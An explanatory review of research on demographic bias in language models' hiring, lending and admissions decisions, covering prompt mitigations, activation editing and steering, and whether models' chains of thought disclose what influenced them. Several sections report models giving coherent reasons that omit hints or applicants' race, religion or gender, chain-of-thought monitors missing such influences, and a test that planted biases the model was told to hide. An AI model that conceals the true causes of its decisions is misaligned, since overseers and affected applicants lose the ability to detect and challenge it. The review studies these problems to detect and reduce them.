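Adding an instruction to the prompt is the easiest form of mitigation because anyone who uses a model can do it. Tamkin and colleagues removed most of Claude 2.0's measured bias this way, but later results are weaker.

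Huijzer and Chen (2025), in *Discrimination by LLMs*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o to make 70 kinds of decision in English and Dutch, varying age, gender and six ethnic or national backgrounds. For each decision, they measured the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest chance of a "yes". Their best instruction cut this gap by 27% on average. It set out rules about equality, described the model as an expert in unbiased decisions, and listed steps to follow.

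In English, all of the instructions helped GPT-4o, but not all of them helped GPT-3.5. The instructions also cut bias more when the prompt stated a person's group (15% on average) than when only a name suggested it (9%). Tamkin and colleagues may have had more success partly because they averaged over decisions, which lets opposite gaps cancel. Subtracting the lowest group's result from the highest group's counts every difference, whichever group it favours.

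A 27% reduction can still leave a large bias. On the ten decisions where its answer was not almost certain, GPT-4o was 19 percentage points more likely to say "yes" to African-American people than to European-American people when the prompts were in Dutch and stated the person's background. Removing 27% of that gap would leave about 14 points. The models showed almost no bias when summarizing the same requests, even before mitigation, so the task affected bias more than any instruction did.

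*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested two additions to a hiring prompt on models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. One told the model to uphold the company's values of diversity, equity and inclusion by evaluating everyone fairly, and the other asked for its reasons. Without the additions, the models were about 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, but most recommended lower pay for the woman. Neither addition reliably reduced these gaps, though both worked somewhat better on pay.

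Asking for reasons also made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone. An employer who asked for reasons in order to treat women and men equally would reject many more of both.

Gerszberg and colleagues measure bias in a way that can't show how much an instruction helped. Their score is 1 minus the p-value of the difference between genders, so with thousands of answers it is close to 1 even for modest gaps. A gap of six standard errors scores 0.999999998, and a gap half that size scores 0.997. The team then counted how often an added instruction lowered the score at all, so a trivial improvement counted as much as removing the bias entirely.

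### A realistic employer brings the bias back

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether anti-bias instructions that work in simple experiments still work when the prompt resembles a real hiring task. They used real information technology résumés, changed the names and pronouns to signal race and gender, and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a long statement about equal opportunity.

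The instructions seemed to work in the simple version, where average racial gaps were 2 percentage points or less in four open models. The researchers then added an employer's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its public careers page. When the employer was Meta, gaps appeared in favour of Black candidates.

| Advantage for Black candidates, in percentage points | Simple prompt | With Meta's details | With Meta's details, after internal editing |
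|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 |

These are averages over the four instructions. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Women generally gained too, but by less. The gaps stayed about the same size when the researchers deleted every passage about diversity from Meta's page, to test whether its praise of diversity explained them. They also appeared with descriptions of General Motors and of the software company Palantir.

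The gap grew from 1.9 to 11.6 points partly because Mistral recommended fewer candidates overall. In the simple version, it recommended interviews for 87% of candidates, which left little room for a gap. With Meta's details, it recommended 40%. If its scores follow a bell curve, the preference behind the 11.6-point gap would have produced a gap of about 6 points at the higher rate. The simple test found only 1.9, so the added details also strengthened the preference.

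The effect of reasoning on Gemini's gap also depended on how selective the model was. When Gemini wrote a sentence or two of reasoning before answering, its gap fell from 8.4 points to almost nothing, but its acceptance rate rose from 49% to 87%. When it was also told to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the rate fell to 47% and the gap returned to about 7 points. Karvonen and Marks describe the gap as disappearing and returning in all the commercial models, but GPT-4o's gap was still 3.8 points with reasoning and rose only to 4.6 under the stricter standard.

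The experiment shows that an employer can't rely on an instruction just because it passed a simple test. It can't show that the instructions were useless, because the researchers did not run the realistic version without them, and the gaps might have been even larger in that case.

### Editing the model's internal activity

Karvonen and Marks also tried changing the models' activations, the numbers a model computes at each layer. They gave each model texts about Black and white people and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between the two averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction u that represents race. They found a direction for gender in the same way.

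Next, they calculated how far each group's average lies along u and took the midpoint, b. While the model reads a résumé, the edit replaces each set of activations v with

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

where v·u is the position of v along the direction. If one group averages 6 and the other 2, the midpoint is 4. A résumé at 5.5 moves to 4, and so does one at 1.8, while everything at right angles to that direction stays the same. The edit applies at every layer and to every fragment of text, whoever the candidate is.

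This worked much better than instructions alone. With Meta's details, the average racial gaps fell below 1 point in all four models. With General Motors' details and the top-10% rule, they fell from about 2.5–6 points to less than 1. The test was fairly demanding because the directions came from artificial decisions that Tamkin and colleagues had written, while the résumés were real. But the paper's claim that the remaining bias was always below 2.5% holds only for averages over the four instructions. For individual instructions, gaps of up to 4.5 points for race and 5.4 for gender remained.

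The edit had little effect on general ability. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, three of the models lost about 1 point or less and Gemma 3 12B lost 3.7. The edit changed hiring recommendations more. With Meta's details, Gemma 3 12B recommended 48% of white candidates and 59% of Black candidates before the edit, and 67% of all candidates after it. Mistral's rate fell from 40% to 33%, slightly below its earlier rate for white candidates.

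The researchers attribute these changes mainly to the correction of bias. Bias correction can't fully explain them, because removing a preference should bring the two groups to an acceptance rate somewhere between their old ones. The edit evidently also made one model more lenient and the other stricter, and the experiment doesn't show whether the newly accepted or rejected candidates deserved those decisions. The method requires access to a model's internals, so an employer that uses a commercial model over the internet would need the provider to apply it.

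### Control vectors and mortgage rates

A similar experiment in lending had more modest results. Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, asked five open models to set interest rates for 197 simulated mortgage applicants, each in a Black and a white version. When the file included income, debts and credit score, every model set higher rates on average for the Black versions, by 5 to 32 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

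The researchers built a control vector for race from the activations for pairs of sentences that differed only in the words "Black" and "white". They added different multiples of the vector to the activations to find the one that brought the two versions' rates closest together. These are the results when the full file stated the applicant's race.

| Model | Average difference before | Average difference after | Applicants with different offers, before | Applicants with different offers, after |
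|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 14.0 | 3.9 | 52 | 19 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.4 | 9.5 | 31 | 10 |
| Command R | 23.5 | 12.8 | 64 | 53 |
| Command R+ | 17.6 | 12.0 | 75 | 55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.5 | 6.1 | 24 | 23 |

The differences are absolute values in basis points, so errors in opposite directions do not cancel. On the average loan of $285,000, Mistral's 14 points come to about $400 in first-year interest, and the 3.9 points that remained after mitigation come to about $110. Across all versions of the test, mitigation reduced the differences by an average of 33%, but in every version some applicants still got different offers.

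Even these figures are probably optimistic, because Cook and Kazinnik chose the vector's strength using the same 197 applicants on whom they measured its success. That strength may work less well on other applicants.

This method could also be legally difficult to use. The researchers applied the vector only to the Black versions or only to the white ones, whichever brought the rates closer. A bank that did the same would need to know each applicant's race and process the file differently because of it, which is hard to reconcile with a law that forbids lenders from treating applicants differently by race. Karvonen and Marks avoid this problem because their edit treats every candidate's file the same way.

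### Whether longer reasoning helps

In the word association tests by Apsel and Jones, chain-of-thought reasoning, which gives a model a chance to detect a stereotype before answering, cut the bias sharply in the OpenAI and Anthropic models but not in Gemini or Llama. With all the models pooled, reasoning significantly changed the bias for 10 of the 15 stereotypes. The effect was largest for associations between race and guilt and between gender and careers, and there was almost none for skin tone or weight.

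Apsel and Jones suggest that words such as "dark" and "fat" have common meanings unrelated to people, so a model may not detect that those lists test for prejudice.

Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, tested five open models on questions about gender that lack the information needed to answer them, so the correct choice is always an option such as "cannot be determined". Each model answered every question directly, and again after a prompt to think step by step.

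| Share of "cannot be determined" answers, direct → step by step | BBQ | SocioEconomicQA | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 43% → 76% | 22% → 31% | 32% → 40% | 46% → 48% |
| Mistral 7B | 64% → 95% | 65% → 79% | 60% → 60% | 69% → 83% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 98% → 97% | 95% → 93% | 82% → 75% | 71% → 74% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 99.9% → 99.9% | 97% → 93% | 78% → 69% | 92% → 90% |
| QwQ | 97% → 99% | 85% → 68% | 64% → 64% | 78% → 77% |

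Llama and Mistral improved or held steady on every set of questions. The two Qwen 2.5 models mostly got worse, although they started from much higher scores. The paper's text describes QwQ, a model trained specifically to reason, as consistently less willing to abstain, but the reported results show this on only two of the four sets.

Counting abstentions can miss changes in bias. On StereoSet, QwQ abstained equally often in both conditions, but when it chose an answer, its lean towards the stereotype doubled, from 0.35 to 0.70 on a scale from −1 to 1. On SocioEconomicQA, Qwen 2.5 7B abstained slightly less after reasoning, but its lean fell from 0.65 to 0.34. A developer could call either result an improvement or a failure, depending on the measure chosen.

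Pearman and colleagues also trained small programs to predict each model's choice from its internal activity. The predictions were usually accurate with or without reasoning, and the team concludes that reasoning hides gender bias without removing it. This evidence is weak because a program should be able to predict a model's answer from the internal activity that produces it, whether or not the model is biased.

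The two studies' results differ partly because they tested different kinds of reasoning. The OpenAI and Anthropic models that improved in the word tests had reasoning built in, while Llama was only prompted to think step by step. Built-in reasoning doesn't always help, since it helped Gemini little in the word tests and made QwQ worse on some questions.

### Why bias persists

Developers tend to remove bias from the cases they measure. Pearman and colleagues found that models abstained most on BBQ and made openly biased statements in their reasoning only on SocioEconomicQA, the newest of the four sets. When answering some BBQ questions, the models repeated text word for word from a different part of the test. They had probably seen BBQ during training, so a high score may partly reflect memory. A test that developers have never used in training would better show how a model handles unfamiliar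 cases.

Nobody can test every situation in which a company might use a model. Ten details that a prompt can include or omit make 1,024 combinations, and Karvonen and Marks found that adding one detail can bring back a gap. Editing the model's activations reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Karvonen and Marks cite other researchers who had tried to erase race from two smaller models, which roughly halved the bias but worked poorly when the prompt's format changed.

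A model can remain biased after a mitigation that removes only the explicit signal, because other details can act as proxies for it. Karvonen and Marks took the names off the résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network. Howard and Morehouse are historically Black colleges, while Georgetown and Emory are mostly white. Mistral and Gemma 3 12B each favoured candidates from the Black colleges by 7.6 points. After the internal edit, Mistral favoured candidates from the mostly white colleges by 1 point, which suggests that it had treated the colleges as a sign of race and that the edit also reduced the effect of this proxy.

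Cook and Kazinnik had less success with universities. They compared Howard with Brigham Young University. When the file contained only a credit score and a university, their vector reduced Mistral 7B's average difference between the two from 29 to 16 basis points, but the number of applicants with different offers rose from 58 to 72. Brigham Young is closely associated with the Mormon church, so the two universities also differ in religion, and a vector for race would not remove any effect of religion.

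A mitigation can also overcorrect a bias or make it worse. After the edit, Gemma 3 12B favoured candidates from the mostly white colleges by 2.1 points. Instructions carry a similar risk when the user assumes which group needs protection. The mortgage models charged Black applicants more, while the hiring models favoured Black candidates, so an instruction to help disadvantaged groups could narrow the mortgage gap but widen the hiring gap.

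Results for the four instructions in the hiring experiment suggest that the effect of wording depends on the model. When one instruction asked Mistral to check whether a job requirement might unfairly exclude protected groups, it favoured Black candidates by 14.9 points. The gap was only 4.1 points with another instruction, which explicitly ruled out discrimination both against historically disadvantaged groups and in their favour. With Gemini the order was reversed, with gaps of 5.4 points for the first instruction and 10.8 for the second. An employer would have to test the wording on the model it uses, and test it again when the provider replaces that model.

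## Whether a model's stated reasons reveal what moved its decision

A language model's explanation can be coherent and still omit a cause of the decision. The model calculates each word from everything in the prompt, so an applicant's name can make "reject" slightly more likely even if the model never mentions it. When the model reasons before it decides, the name can also affect which arguments it writes, and the decision follows from those arguments.

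Such an influence matters most in borderline cases. Suppose a trait raises the log odds of approval by 0.3. An applicant's chance of approval would rise from 50% to 57%, but from 95% to only 96%. The trait therefore mostly changes decisions where the file contains good arguments for both answers, and the model can support either one with facts.

Some of a model's computation never appears as text. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that many leading models answer more accurately when they first process meaningless filler. On one task, filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 46% to 57%, although the filler contained no steps that a reader could check.

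### Hints that change an answer

Researchers rarely know the true cause of a model's decision, so many of them introduce a known influence and check whether the model's explanation mentions it. Turpin, Michael and colleagues did this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added hints to prompts, such as a user's remark suggesting a particular answer or a pattern in the positions of earlier correct answers. The models shifted towards the hinted answers, but their chains of thought gave other reasons and did not mention the hints.

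In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) repeated this kind of test on reasoning models, which are trained to solve problems through a long chain of thought. One hint was a claim that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. They kept the questions on which a model switched to the professor's answer, and had another model judge whether the chain of thought acknowledged the influence. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged it 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model. The rate for R1 fell to 25% when the hint was a black square beside the suggested answer. When a user objected and asked "Are you sure?", almost no model acknowledged that the objection had changed its answer.

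Training may explain part of the difference. Developers of non-reasoning models often reward the whole response, and a rater may mistake an honest remark about the professor for confusion. DeepSeek-R1's training mainly rewarded correct final answers, so the wording of its reasoning mattered less. When Chua and Evans used GPT-4o as the rater, it strongly preferred responses that didn't mention the hint. This evidence is indirect because they had no access to the companies' reward models.

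*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged the hint in 70% of these. The rate ranged from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged a hint from a stolen answer key 79% of the time, but a claim about their own earlier answer only 36% of the time.

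These rates depend heavily on the judge. Claude Sonnet 4 found an acknowledgement in 68% of Qwen3.5-27B's cases, while a combination of keyword matching and three other models found one in 99%. Rates also differ between experiments. DeepSeek-R1's was 75% in Young's experiment and 59% with the professor hint in Chua and Evans's. A disclosure rate is therefore specific to the model, the kind of hint and the judge, so it can't be applied to loan decisions.

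Young also searched the text for words related to each hint. These words appeared in about 88% of the chains of thought but only 29% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this as suppression, but final answers are usually short and leave out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, an employee who sees only the final answer misses most of the disclosures.

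### Influences that a model has to infer

A professor's opinion is explicit, whereas a name or dialect only implies that a person belongs to a group. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) compared stated and implied influences by giving 15 models questions along with information about the user's preferences, such as political views. Some prompts summarised the preference, while others contained emails, notes or browsing history from which the model had to infer it.

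When an answer followed the preference, all 15 models were less likely to record a decision to tailor it if the preference was implied rather than stated. Among the 11 models that rated the cues' clarity, the difference remained when the stated and implied versions were about equally clear. Telling the models to name the source of each piece of information, or warning them that a monitor would read their reasoning, did not reliably solve the problem.

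Gema and colleagues then had GPT-5.6 Luna look for answers that the preference had influenced. It scored between 0.71 and 0.73, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Giving it the chain of thought as well as the prompt and answer raised its score by at most 0.02. The experiment concerned users' opinions, not applicants' race or gender, but the same difficulty arises when a name is the only clue to an applicant's group on a résumé.

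In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton (2025) changed elements of questions and compared their measured effects on a model's answers with the influences that the model's explanations implied. On a social bias task, some explanations hid the effect of bias.

### A search for unstated causes

Researchers who plant hints can test only the causes they have chosen. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin and colleagues searched for causes already at work in realistic decisions. They tested seven models: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash, QwQ-32B and two sizes of Gemma 3 (12B and 27B). The models decided whether to interview job candidates, approve loans and admit students to a university. The hiring test used 1,336 inputs from Karvonen and Marks's experiment, the loan test used 2,500 invented applications, and the admissions test used 1,500.

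The procedure starts with a list of possible causes. A program groups similar files. OpenAI's o3 then reads 30 of them, without seeing the tested model's answers, and proposes factors that might influence a biased person. For each factor, another model writes two versions of a file, for example one in a formal tone and one in a casual tone, and a third model checks whether the edits changed anything else that matters.

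Next, the researchers drop any factor cited as a reason in more than 30% of the tested model's explanations for the original files, since it is already disclosed. They test the remaining factors on about 200 pairs of files and double the sample at each later stage, applying McNemar's test to the flipped decisions. They also drop any factor that the explanations cite in more than 30% of the pairs where the decision flipped. A factor that passes both checks and has a statistically significant effect counts as an unverbalized bias.

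For Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions, the procedure began with 152 factors. It dropped 68 because the model's ordinary explanations cited them, 59 because its explanations of flipped decisions cited them, and 22 because they had no clear effect. The remaining three were ethnicity, race and religion, though ethnicity and race largely overlap.

The exact limit of 30% matters little because only 11% of factors had citation rates between 20% and 40% in the ordinary explanations.

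### One debt ratio and two verdicts

The loan application that Claude Sonnet 4 both rejected and approved came from a 44-year-old professor with an income of $77,460 and a credit score of 774. He wanted $3,918 for a holiday abroad, and his debt-to-income ratio was 53.6%. If that ratio measures yearly debt payments, he was already paying about $3,460 a month. Repaying the new loan over a year would add about $330 a month before interest and raise the ratio to about 59%.

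A cautious lender could reasonably object to the existing debt, while a more generous one could consider the new loan too small to matter. When the applicant was Christian, the model wrote that his good credit score did not cancel out the debt burden. When the applicant was Hindu, it cited the same score as evidence that he had managed heavy debts before. The two explanations differed only in how much weight they gave the same facts. Across the flipped decisions in this test, 12.4% of explanations cited religion.

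Each explanation makes sense alone, but together they don't follow a consistent lending policy. A written rule, such as rejecting every ratio above 50%, would leave less room for the model to weigh the same number differently. But the rule could still disadvantage a group whose members tend to have more debt.

In another pair, the model even interpreted the same income differently when the applicant's stated race changed. A 55-year-old janitor reported an income of $156,564. When the file described him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 treated the income as a sign of possible fraud because janitors usually earn much less. When the file described him as African American, the model called his income strong and approved the loan.

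When a model decides differently on two versions of the same file, the flip could be random. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) found that changing applicants' demographic details altered GPT-6.1 Sol's shortlists less than running the model again did. But when Arcuschin and colleagues tested ethnicity on 1,490 files, the minority versions were approved 6 percentage points more often. Their p-value implies that about 150 decisions flipped, roughly 120 in favour of the minority version and 30 against it. The explanations cited ethnicity in only 1.7% of the flipped pairs, which is two or three of them.

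### The biases that the search found

| Task | What the models favoured | Models affected, out of seven | Shift in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Women | 5 | 2.8–5.1 |
| Hiring | Black candidates | 5 | 2.7–5.1 |
| Hiring | Fluency in Spanish | 1 | 4.0 |
| Loans | Women | 5 | 1.5–2.8 |
| Loans | Ethnic or racial minorities | 2 | 2.0–6.0 |
| Loans | Minority religions | 1 | 3.7 |
| Loans | Good English | 3 | 2.1–4.8 |
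| Loans | Formal tone | 2 | 3.3–4.4 |
| Admissions | Women | 3 | 2.6–6.0 |
| Admissions | Ethnic or racial minorities | 4 | 2.6–5.8 |

Across all three tasks, in six of the models (leaving out Grok), the paper reports 22 gender biases, all in favour of women, and 21 racial or ethnic biases, all in favour of minorities. These 43 findings are not all independent, because the search often tested one trait in several ways, so "favours women" and "favours men" can both appear on the list for a single model.

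A more recent experiment, *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (2026), found preferences in much the same direction. At least 16 of 18 models rated women higher than men for credit, jobs and rental housing, and at least 14 rated Black applicants higher than white ones. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest overcorrection in post-training as a possible cause but did not test it. Wang and colleagues found that these preferences grew during post-training, which is consistent with that explanation but does not prove it.

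The preferences for formal tone and good English are less familiar, and an audit limited to protected groups would miss them. In one pair of loan applications with identical finances, Gemma 3 12B rejected the version with grammatical errors and approved the one in flawless English. Its explanation for the rejection cited the credit score of 584, which was the same in both versions.

A model may disclose a factor in one task and omit it in another. In hiring, good English raised the acceptance rate by 21.5 points, but explanations mentioned it 79% of the time, so it did not count as an unverbalized factor. In the loan test, Gemma 3 12B's explanations mentioned good English in only 1% of flipped decisions.

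QwQ-32B showed the preference for Spanish even though the job did not require it. To test whether models favor any second language, the researchers tried Spanish, French, German and Mandarin on four other models, with 200 pairs each. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5 points in all four. French and German had little effect, and Mandarin had a clear effect only in Gemma 3 12B. The models may therefore have reacted partly to the ethnicity that Spanish suggests, but none of these results met the full procedure's stricter standard.

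Arcuschin and colleagues also compared QwQ-32B with a non-reasoning model built on the same base. In the loan test, each model had three unverbalized biases and disclosed about 97% of the factors that significantly affected its decisions. The researchers conclude that reasoning models may not disclose natural biases any better, in contrast to Chua and Evans's result with planted hints. But the disclosure measure is too coarse to settle this, because it counts a factor as disclosed whether explanations cite it 31% or 100% of the time. One model could disclose its reasons far more often than the other and still get the same score.

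### Planted biases, human raters and flawed edits

To check the method, the researchers planted biases in Gemma 3 27B by instructing it to favour or disfavour applicants based on one of 20 factors, and either to hide this or to state it openly. The search found 34 of the 40 hidden biases, always with the correct direction, and excluded all 40 open ones. But for the hidden biases, they told the model to "always" approve or reject based on the factor, so these biases were probably much larger than a natural shift of 3 points.

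The search can easily miss small biases. With 1,600 pairs and a typical corrected threshold, it has an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 4.6 points. When the team repeated the loan test on Gemma 3 12B five times, it found a gender bias every time but a preference for minority ethnicity only twice. Finding no bias is therefore weak evidence that a model is unbiased.

Two of the paper's authors also checked GPT-5-mini, the model that decided whether explanations cited a factor. They judged 100 examples themselves, and GPT-5-mini matched their consensus on 84. It more often marked a factor as cited when it wasn't than missed a real citation. Such false citations make the search overlook some unverbalized biases, and they caused all six misses in the planted test. But this tendency also makes the biases that the search does report more credible.

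Flawed edits are a more serious problem. The quality check removed 235 of 556 proposed factors, including 167 of 257 for hiring. One edit meant to make a candidate seem older added jobs from twenty years earlier, which also gave the candidate more experience. Removing that factor prevented a false finding but left the suspected age bias untested.

Some flaws got through the check. In one loan pair about tone, the casual applicant wants a holiday to "relax and have some great times", while the formal applicant wants a family holiday. Gemma 3 27B rejected the casual applicant and approved the formal one. A lender might consider a family holiday less frivolous, so tone may not be the only cause of the different decisions.

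Finally, the search can't find a bias that nobody proposes. o3 reads only 30 files for each task, and it may fail to propose a factor that matters or never read a file that contains it. People can add their own suggestions, but they can overlook factors too.

### Why Grok's openness is hard to interpret

Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned applicants' backgrounds much more often than the other models. In the admissions test, 67.5% of its ordinary explanations discussed whether an applicant seemed to belong to a minority, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In one explanation, it inferred from the name Shanice that the applicant was probably from an underrepresented group and counted this in her favour.

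The other six models had 30 unverbalized biases between them, and only three of these also appeared in Grok. Arcuschin and colleagues call Grok the most transparent model, but 17 of the remaining 27 factors showed no significant effect on its decisions. Grok mentioned the other ten too often for them to count as unverbalized.

The paper's claim that the bias about perceived minorities works identically in Grok and GPT-4.1 goes beyond its evidence. Grok mentioned this factor so often that the procedure dropped it before measuring its effect. Grok may have favoured minority applicants as much as GPT-4.1 did, or more, or not at all.

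Mentioning a trait doesn't prove that it affected the decision. In loan cases, Grok sometimes noted an applicant's background and then dismissed it as irrelevant, which may have been accurate. But the researchers' definition also counts an explicit dismissal as disclosure, so a model that wrote "religion is not a factor" and still favoured one religion could be counted as disclosing its bias.

Even an accurate disclosure doesn't remove the bias. An applicant who loses a place because of ethnicity is no better off for being told so, and US law forbids lenders to consider religion even if they disclose it. Disclosure does give a reviewer something to challenge. A developer who only discourages a model from mentioning such factors could make matters worse, because instructions can hide an influence without reducing it. Duzan (2026) found in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence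 Settings* that realistic additions to a system's instructions can have this effect.

### What a reader can learn from the reasons

Bengio, Bloom and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that reading models' reasoning is a valuable way to catch an intention to misbehave, although, like every known oversight method, it misses some cases. Their argument is strongest for complex tasks, where a model may need to write down intermediate steps to succeed. A model needs no such steps to slightly favor some loan applicants, so the preference can easily be absent from its written reasoning.

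Explanations reveal many of the larger influences on a model's decisions. When Arcuschin and colleagues changed a job candidate's address from a distant country to the employer's city, acceptance rose by 20 points, and the explanations mentioned location in every pair where the decision changed. Signs of a willingness to learn raised acceptance by 18 points, and the explanations also mentioned this factor in every pair where the decision changed. An employer who considered either factor unfair could discover its influence by reading the explanations.

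The absence of a trait from an explanation is much weaker evidence. Suppose religion decides 50 of 1,000 loan applications, and the explanations mention it in 12% of those 50 cases and never in the others. Six explanations would then mention religion, but it would also have decided 44 of the other 994 applications. When an explanation doesn't mention religion, the chance that religion decided the application therefore falls only from 5% to 4.4%. If explanations mentioned religion in 70% of the cases it decided, matching the overall disclosure rate in Young's tests, the chance would fall to about 1.6%.

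A lender can use the explanations to choose what to test. If several of them mention an applicant's neighbourhood, the lender can change the neighbourhood in a large sample of files and count how many decisions change. It also needs to test traits that the explanations never mention, because reading the explanations would not have uncovered most of the 50 religious cases.

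## Bias inside models whose decisions look fair

A lender could test a model on thousands of matched applications, find that the applicant's name makes no difference to approvals, and still have a model that distinguishes between Black and white applicants internally. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. The internal distinction could be a bias that post-training has hidden and that might return, or information that the model holds but does not use.

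### Layers and internal representations

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which works from the results of the previous one. At every layer, the model's internal representation of each text fragment in context is a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Karvonen and Marks edited these activations in their hiring experiment. The list for the last fragment matters most for a decision because the model calculates its answer from that list, which can hold information from the whole prompt.

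To find out how names affect this list, researchers give the model pairs of applications that differ only in the name and subtract one list from the other at each layer. They average the differences over many pairs so that the quirks of individual names mostly cancel out. The length of the average difference vector measures how far apart the two groups are inside the model.

A model's internal representation can differ between groups without that difference affecting its decisions. Suppose a representation has only two numbers, and the model approves a loan if they add up to at least 5. An applicant from group A has the numbers 4 and 2, and an applicant from group B with the same finances has 2 and 4. You could tell the groups apart by checking which number is larger, but both sums are 6, so the model approves both applicants. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray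 disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about medical models. The last layer gives each number its own weight, so the numbers can reveal a patient's race even if race plays no part in the diagnosis.

Activation steering tests whether a difference can affect the decision. While the model reads an application, researchers change its representation h at one layer to

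h′ = h + αμ

where μ is the average difference between the groups and α is the strength of the push. A negative α pushes towards the other group. The remaining layers then run as usual, and the researchers check whether the decision has changed. In the example with two numbers, μ is (−2, 2), and no strength could change the sum.

### The mortgage experiment

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), two researchers from the Bank of England, used both methods on mortgage decisions. They tested Gemma 3 12B, a 48-layer model from Google, on 1,500 pairs of applications they had invented. The applications in each pair had the same income, credit score, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county, but one had a name common among white Americans and the other a name common among Black Americans. The model could answer only "A" for approval or "B" for denial.

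The model approved 27.27% of the applications with white-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names. The decisions differed in only 22 pairs, 12 in favour of the white name and 10 in favour of the Black name. The margin of error was about 0.6 percentage points, so a large gap is unlikely. The model also approved more applicants with high credit scores, so it was using the information in the files.

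The difference vector grew from almost nothing in the model's first layer to a length of about 1,200 in the second-to-last. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the model amplifies the racial signal. But the difference was about 1% of the size of the whole representation both at layer 24, where it began to grow, and at layer 46, where it peaked. Much of the growth between those layers therefore occurred because the whole representation grew.

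In the last layer, the length fell to about 8, which Tripathy and Buckmann interpret as a final safeguard against bias. This is doubtful, because the two versions of an application also became slightly less similar in direction there, and they should have become more similar if the layer were erasing the difference. The layer may instead shrink all the numbers.

For the steering test, the researchers took 100 of the pairs and pushed the representations towards the other group, at strengths from 5 to 40.

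| Applications | Push towards | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| White name, approved | Black names | Nearly all, at strength 40 in layers 18 to 24 |
| Black name, approved | White names | Few |
| White name, denied | Black names | Few |
| Black name, denied | White names | Few |

The first row covers 32 applications. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the model has a latent bias that works in one direction, because representations of Black-associated names can cause denials but representations of white-associated names rarely cause approvals.

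Most of the table fits a simpler explanation, that a push towards Black names always lowers the chance of approval and a push towards white names always raises it. The middle two rows would then show few changes because each push reinforces the decision the model had already made. Only the last row is unexpected under this explanation, but many of the denied applicants may have been too far from approval for any push to help, since credit scores started at 300 and the model denied almost three-quarters of all applications. Testing whether the bias works in only one direction would require comparing approvals and denials that were equally close calls.

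The second row helps rule out the possibility that Gemma denied applications whenever someone disturbed its calculations. If it had, pushing approved applicants towards white names would also have caused many denials.

### Same-race names and signals from later layers

Tripathy and Buckmann ran a placebo test to check whether the difference vector reflected race or just differences between names in general. They repeated the procedure with pairs in which both names were white-associated or both were Black-associated. The resulting vectors were much shorter and changed far fewer approvals, so ordinary variation among names doesn't explain the main result.

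The placebo is less conclusive about steering because the method multiplies each vector by the same strengths, so a shorter vector changes the representation less. If the same-race vector is a quarter as long as the original, strength 40 moves the representation only as far as strength 10 would with the original. A stricter test would scale both vectors to the same length.

The difference was largest in the later layers, but steering there had little effect, so the difference could have been a meaningless by-product of the calculation. To test this, Tripathy and Buckmann took the vectors from layers 40 to 46 and added them at layer 24, where decisions were easier to change. At strength 10, the vector from layer 46 reversed all 32 approvals, while layer 24's own vector did not reverse them all.

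This is good evidence that the later layers still contain information that earlier layers can use. It doesn't show that the information becomes more potent, because the later vectors are also longer and so have a stronger effect. It also doesn't show that the model suppresses a bias in its later layers. The model may have already computed its decision by then, in which case applying a vector there couldn't change it.

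### Other models and sparse autoencoders

Tripathy and Buckmann repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. Both models treated the two sets of names alike in their decisions, while the internal difference grew through the layers. But steering Qwen worked best on applications with Black-associated names and in later layers, so its asymmetry was the reverse of Gemma's. If the asymmetry came from a prejudice common in training text, Qwen and Gemma should have shown it in the same direction. The reversal suggests that it depends on how each model happened to develop.

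Steering did not reliably reverse Llama's decisions. At the layers where steering had an effect, the model gave the two permitted answers a combined probability of less than 50%, so it was no longer doing the task properly. The researchers suggest that this result is related to the model's size and don't count it as evidence that Llama is safe.

Tripathy and Buckmann also tried to find the racial signal with sparse autoencoders, programs that break a representation down into a few features from a list of thousands. Ideally, each feature has a recognisable meaning, such as surgery or road building. None of the features that responded differently to the two sets of names had anything to do with race. They suggest that the model spreads the information over many features, or that their list of about 16,000 features was too short.

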